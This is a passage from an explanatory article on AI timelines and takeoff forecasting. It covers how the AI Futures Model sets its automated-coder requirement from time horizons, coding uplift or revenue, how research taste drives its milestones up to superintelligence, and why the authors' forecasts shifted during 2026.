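| Horizon an AC needs | Every doubling equally hard | Each doubling 10% easier than the last |
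|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |
| 3 years | 4.2 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| 125 years | 6.0 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |

If doublings keep getting 10% easier, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 OOMs, so it hardly matters which requirement the user picks. The authors prefer this kind of trend because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, and an exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo says that switching to an exponential trend delays his AC by five years, to 2034, with his other inputs unchanged. If he also assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, as it had recently, the date is 2030.

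Once the program has the AC requirement, it fits an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match the current coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) and reach 100% at the AC requirement. A CES function with a ρ of −2 then combines human and AI coding labour, so the tasks left to people are a severe bottleneck.

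The AI Futures Model has no direct equivalent of Davidson's FLOP gap, which he set by judgement. In this model, the distance between partial and full automation of coding depends on today's uplift and on the AC requirement. This distance is easier to revise than the FLOP gap because new measurements of AI coding arrive every few months. But it covers only coding, and, as with the FLOP gap, nobody has observed the full automation it extends to.

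### Research taste and the steps to superintelligence

Even a perfect coder has to know which experiments to run. The simulation's term for this skill is research taste, which covers choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the simulation, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each of the latter's experiments is worth 3.7 times as much.

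The AI's taste improves by a fixed number of human standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. It replaces the researchers whose taste it has surpassed, and the company's overall taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AI replacements. Thomas Kwa of METR, who wrote out the equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, doubted several of these steps. He thought averaging probably undervalues the best few people, who set the direction for everyone else. The model also implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and Kwa did not know whether that was true.

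Progress in one step of the simulation works like this:

1. The program takes the square root, or something close to it, of total coding labour, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. A hundred times more coders count as about ten times more.
2. It combines the result with the computing power available for experiments, using a CES function with a ρ of about −0.15. Unlimited coding labour therefore can't make up for a lack of chips.
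3. It multiplies this by research taste to get research effort.
4. Research effort raises software efficiency through the usual research equation.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new effective compute, which sets the AI's coding ability and taste for the next step.

The site reports when AI reaches each of five milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace a developer's whole coding staff |
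| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Surpasses the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Surpasses the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

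The authors say they calculate the last two very roughly, because the simulation tracks skill at AI research and has to convert it into skill at everything else.

After the SAR, coding matters less and less, because chips limit how many experiments the company can run. Whether progress accelerates on its own depends mostly on taste. Suppose chips and coding stay the same. The growth rate of software efficiency S is then

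constant · S^(m − β)

where m measures how fast taste improves as software gets better, and β how fast new ideas get harder to find. If m is greater than β, progress speeds itself up, which the authors call a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's central values in December, m was about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. But his estimates are uncertain enough that m was greater than β in 38% of his simulations.

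Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps adding chips. In Lifland's median simulation, going from AC to ASI takes about five years, but Lifland himself expected about two. His forecast is shorter mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and with the rest of the economy. He put the probability that the step takes less than three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the simulation. These figures aren't comparable with the FTM's five-year takeoff, which is measured between different milestones.

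### What users can set

The model has 33 parameters, by Kwa's count. Five main sliders control the most important ones, and an advanced menu has the rest, along with checkboxes that switch off parts of the model. Users can make the time horizon grow exponentially, or faster or slower than that.

Settings can have effects that aren't obvious from their names. When Kwa changed the one that makes each doubling of the horizon easier, the time from AC to ASI rose from 2.7 years to over four, although that setting should affect only the coding stage. One of the developers guessed that the gap grew because AC came later, when the growth of computing power has slowed. To test this, the developer delayed AC to about the same date by lengthening the present doubling time instead, and ASI again came about four years and two months after AC.

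The simulation always follows one leading AI project and divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Kwa asked why the project doesn't choose the best split, as GATE's planner would. A developer replied that it wasn't clear what "best" should mean. A company that cared only about how strong its top model was at the end of the year would use all its chips for experiments and then switch them all to training.

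In the simulation, AI doesn't make chips cheaper or more plentiful, and income from AI doesn't pay for more of them. The simulation also assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland suspected that modeling data separately would make his predicted dates later.

### Why the forecasts moved in April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the authors' AC dates at least 18 months earlier. The table separates the new evidence from the inputs the authors changed.

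| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| New data | METR's revised task set; results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The same |
| Time for the horizon to double | 5.5 months → 4 months | 5.5 months → 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon that an AC needs | 3 years → 1 year | No change reported |
| Median date for an AC | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 |

The doubling times changed mostly because of new data. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, and the newly tested models continued it. Some of the change also comes from reinterpreting older results. Kokotajlo cut the requirement purely on judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he concluded that an AC wouldn't need to handle such long tasks.

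The update doesn't say how much each change contributed, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the horizon grows exponentially and nothing else changes. In December, Kokotajlo expected to wait about four years. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months shortens the wait by 27%, or 13 months. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The total is 19 months, close to the actual shift, and about a third of it comes from the lower requirement. That share is probably too high, because if each doubling gets easier, the last few take less time.

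By the same arithmetic, faster doubling accounts for about 13 months of Lifland's shift of roughly 20 months. The newly tested models presumably account for much of the rest. So new data and its interpretation can move the date by more than a year even if the requirement stays the same. The disagreement between the two men depends more on the requirement. Going from 1 year to 125 years takes seven doublings, or about two and a half years at Lifland's rate if the trend is exponential.

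### When METR can no longer measure the horizon

The model's most important trend, the growth of AI time horizons, is now near the limit of what METR can measure. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that the best AI had a 50% time horizon of about 17 hours by April 2026, and repeats METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Getting from 17 hours to Kokotajlo's requirement of a working year takes about seven more doublings, and getting to 125 years takes about 14. The model uses the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% one, so it needs more doublings than these.

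This matters most for the setting that makes doublings easier. Any upward bend in the trend will probably come at long horizons, where METR lacks tasks that could show it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, found that this setting alone can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. When the model came out, Kokotajlo expected METR to have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, since long tasks are expensive to build and to test on people. He feared that nobody would then know whether horizons were growing towards infinity.

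Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem, because no single time horizon applies to every kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected AI to reach 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%. In his view, AI could meet the horizon requirement on some tasks long before it can replace a coding staff.

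### Coding uplift and revenue as replacements

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives to time horizons for setting the AC requirement. Users can still choose time horizons from a menu, but the authors now prefer uplift. They expect (uplift − 1) to double at a steady rate until it is high enough for AI to replace the coding staff. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference.

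Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes coders twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how that time changes with other inputs.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift for an AC | Wait |
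|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months |

The full model's median requirement is 32, but this adds only four months. The definition of an AC therefore matters much less than it did with time horizons. The uncertainty is now about present uplift, on which the evidence conflicts. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, and Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

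The doubling time is also partly based on Anthropic's surveys. Its staff reported an uplift of 1.25 for a model from September 2025 and 4 for one from April 2026, so the uplift above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. The April model was also unusually capable for its date. The authors correct for that and get a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, in part because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

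In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI approaches an AC, so the date comes sooner than in the simple calculation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update copied Kokotajlo's uplift-based results from the site. The median was October 2027, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were November 2026 and May 2031.

The revenue method fits a curve to the income of the leading AI company. That income has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Readers trusted this method least. Adoption and generous financing can raise income without any improvement in AI, and competition can limit it even when AI improves.

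All three methods gave Kokotajlo roughly the same date, which made him more confident. He also compared events with *AI 2027*. If progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every method after watching the same two years of rapid progress in coding. They concede they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs.

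The August version also simulates the leading company's training runs. In earlier versions, a new algorithm improved AI immediately, though in reality a developer has to train a model with it first. The change slows takeoff somewhat and makes it possible to test policies that restrict the computing power available for AI development. This version also corrects the conversion from dates to effective compute, which had assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up research. That assumption had made the predicted AC too early.

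The site now displays the Epoch index by default instead of effective compute. The authors write that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". However, the simulation still calculates the index directly from effective compute, adding a fixed number of points for each order of magnitude, so the new scale keeps that assumption.

All the published dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the results were too confident even under that assumption. He lowered the probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He also gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum duration of six months, to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

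A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum copy of the August post, pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were as far apart as before, even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away. One of the forecasters replied that this was causing him increasing angst. The August forecasts were still the project's latest in early October.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

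Both Forethought's simulation and the AI Futures Model depend on how much faster AI improves when AI does the research. The AI Futures Project moved its own forecast later, partly because it changed this assumption. The model published with *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than an AC, in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a weaker effect of AI on research before that milestone. The older model had overstated this effect because it ignored diminishing returns and had a bug that inflated the help from early AI. Another year comes from counting experiments as an input to research.

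The authors are very unsure how much coding alone can achieve, with a 90% confidence interval of 2-fold to 201-fold for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour. A July note from METR (2026) gives a simpler version of this calculation. If researchers spend a share b of their time on code and AI multiplies the code they produce by M, research output is multiplied by M^b. If they spend half their time on code, eight times as much code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the work.

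Kwa's February model also limits the effect of coding. It has eight parameters, ignores time horizons, and never lets AI automate quite everything. Software efficiency S grows according to

yearly change in S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, f the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C the company's computing power. When AI can do 99% of tasks, people concentrate on the last 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times more labour. But Kwa's ranges for the exponents put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this speeds up research only 1.6-fold to 5-fold. The rest of the acceleration comes from more computing power and more staff.

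In the median run of Kwa's model, AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. According to METR's note, automation rises steadily with effective compute, and software was already improving about fivefold a year in January 2026, so a strong feedback loop isn't necessary if that pace continues. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. However, his ranges are educated guesses from about 15 hours of work, and the model leaves out research taste, so it can't be used to estimate how fast takeoff would be afterwards.

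Computing power may be less of a limit than these exponents suggest. Kwa himself pointed out that a superhuman researcher might learn to get more from each experiment. Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less computing power, and adjusted his takeoff forecast accordingly.

Direct measurements of AI doing research are scarce. METR had six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, try to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the models made only small contributions, but they started from the 78th record, when people had already found many of the easy improvements. METR estimates that a further 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, most of it spent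 on ideas that fail.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples, since many observers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, early gains are a poor guide to the speed of later research, because agents can solve the easy problems quickly without making the hard ones any easier.

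Evidence from everyday programming has a similar weakness. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the work in one software repository would have taken an engineer without AI. It found signs of uplift but no causal evidence, because it could not observe the same engineers working without AI. According to Kwa, Greenblatt believes that AI was already writing over 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but that most of this code had low value. The amount of code AI writes can therefore rise much faster than the pace of research.

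*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, goes through a series of simple models of AI speeding up AI research. In a July 2026 note, the two METR researchers explain that they want to know whether to expect capabilities to grow even faster than in the past five years (METR 2026).

Research taste is even harder to measure, and small changes to it can have large effects. Before the August update, the evaluation group P-Zero Research shared unpublished results suggesting that AI's taste was improving faster than the authors had thought. In its preliminary tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the ratio between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4.

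If β stays at its December value, those two changes raise m from about 0.25 to 0.29. Each doubling of research speed would then take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo estimates the first input at 3. With the same ratio and β, that would make m about 0.38, enough for progress to speed itself up. Whether a takeoff needs ever more chips or accelerates without them therefore depends on the first input, for which P-Zero has only preliminary results.
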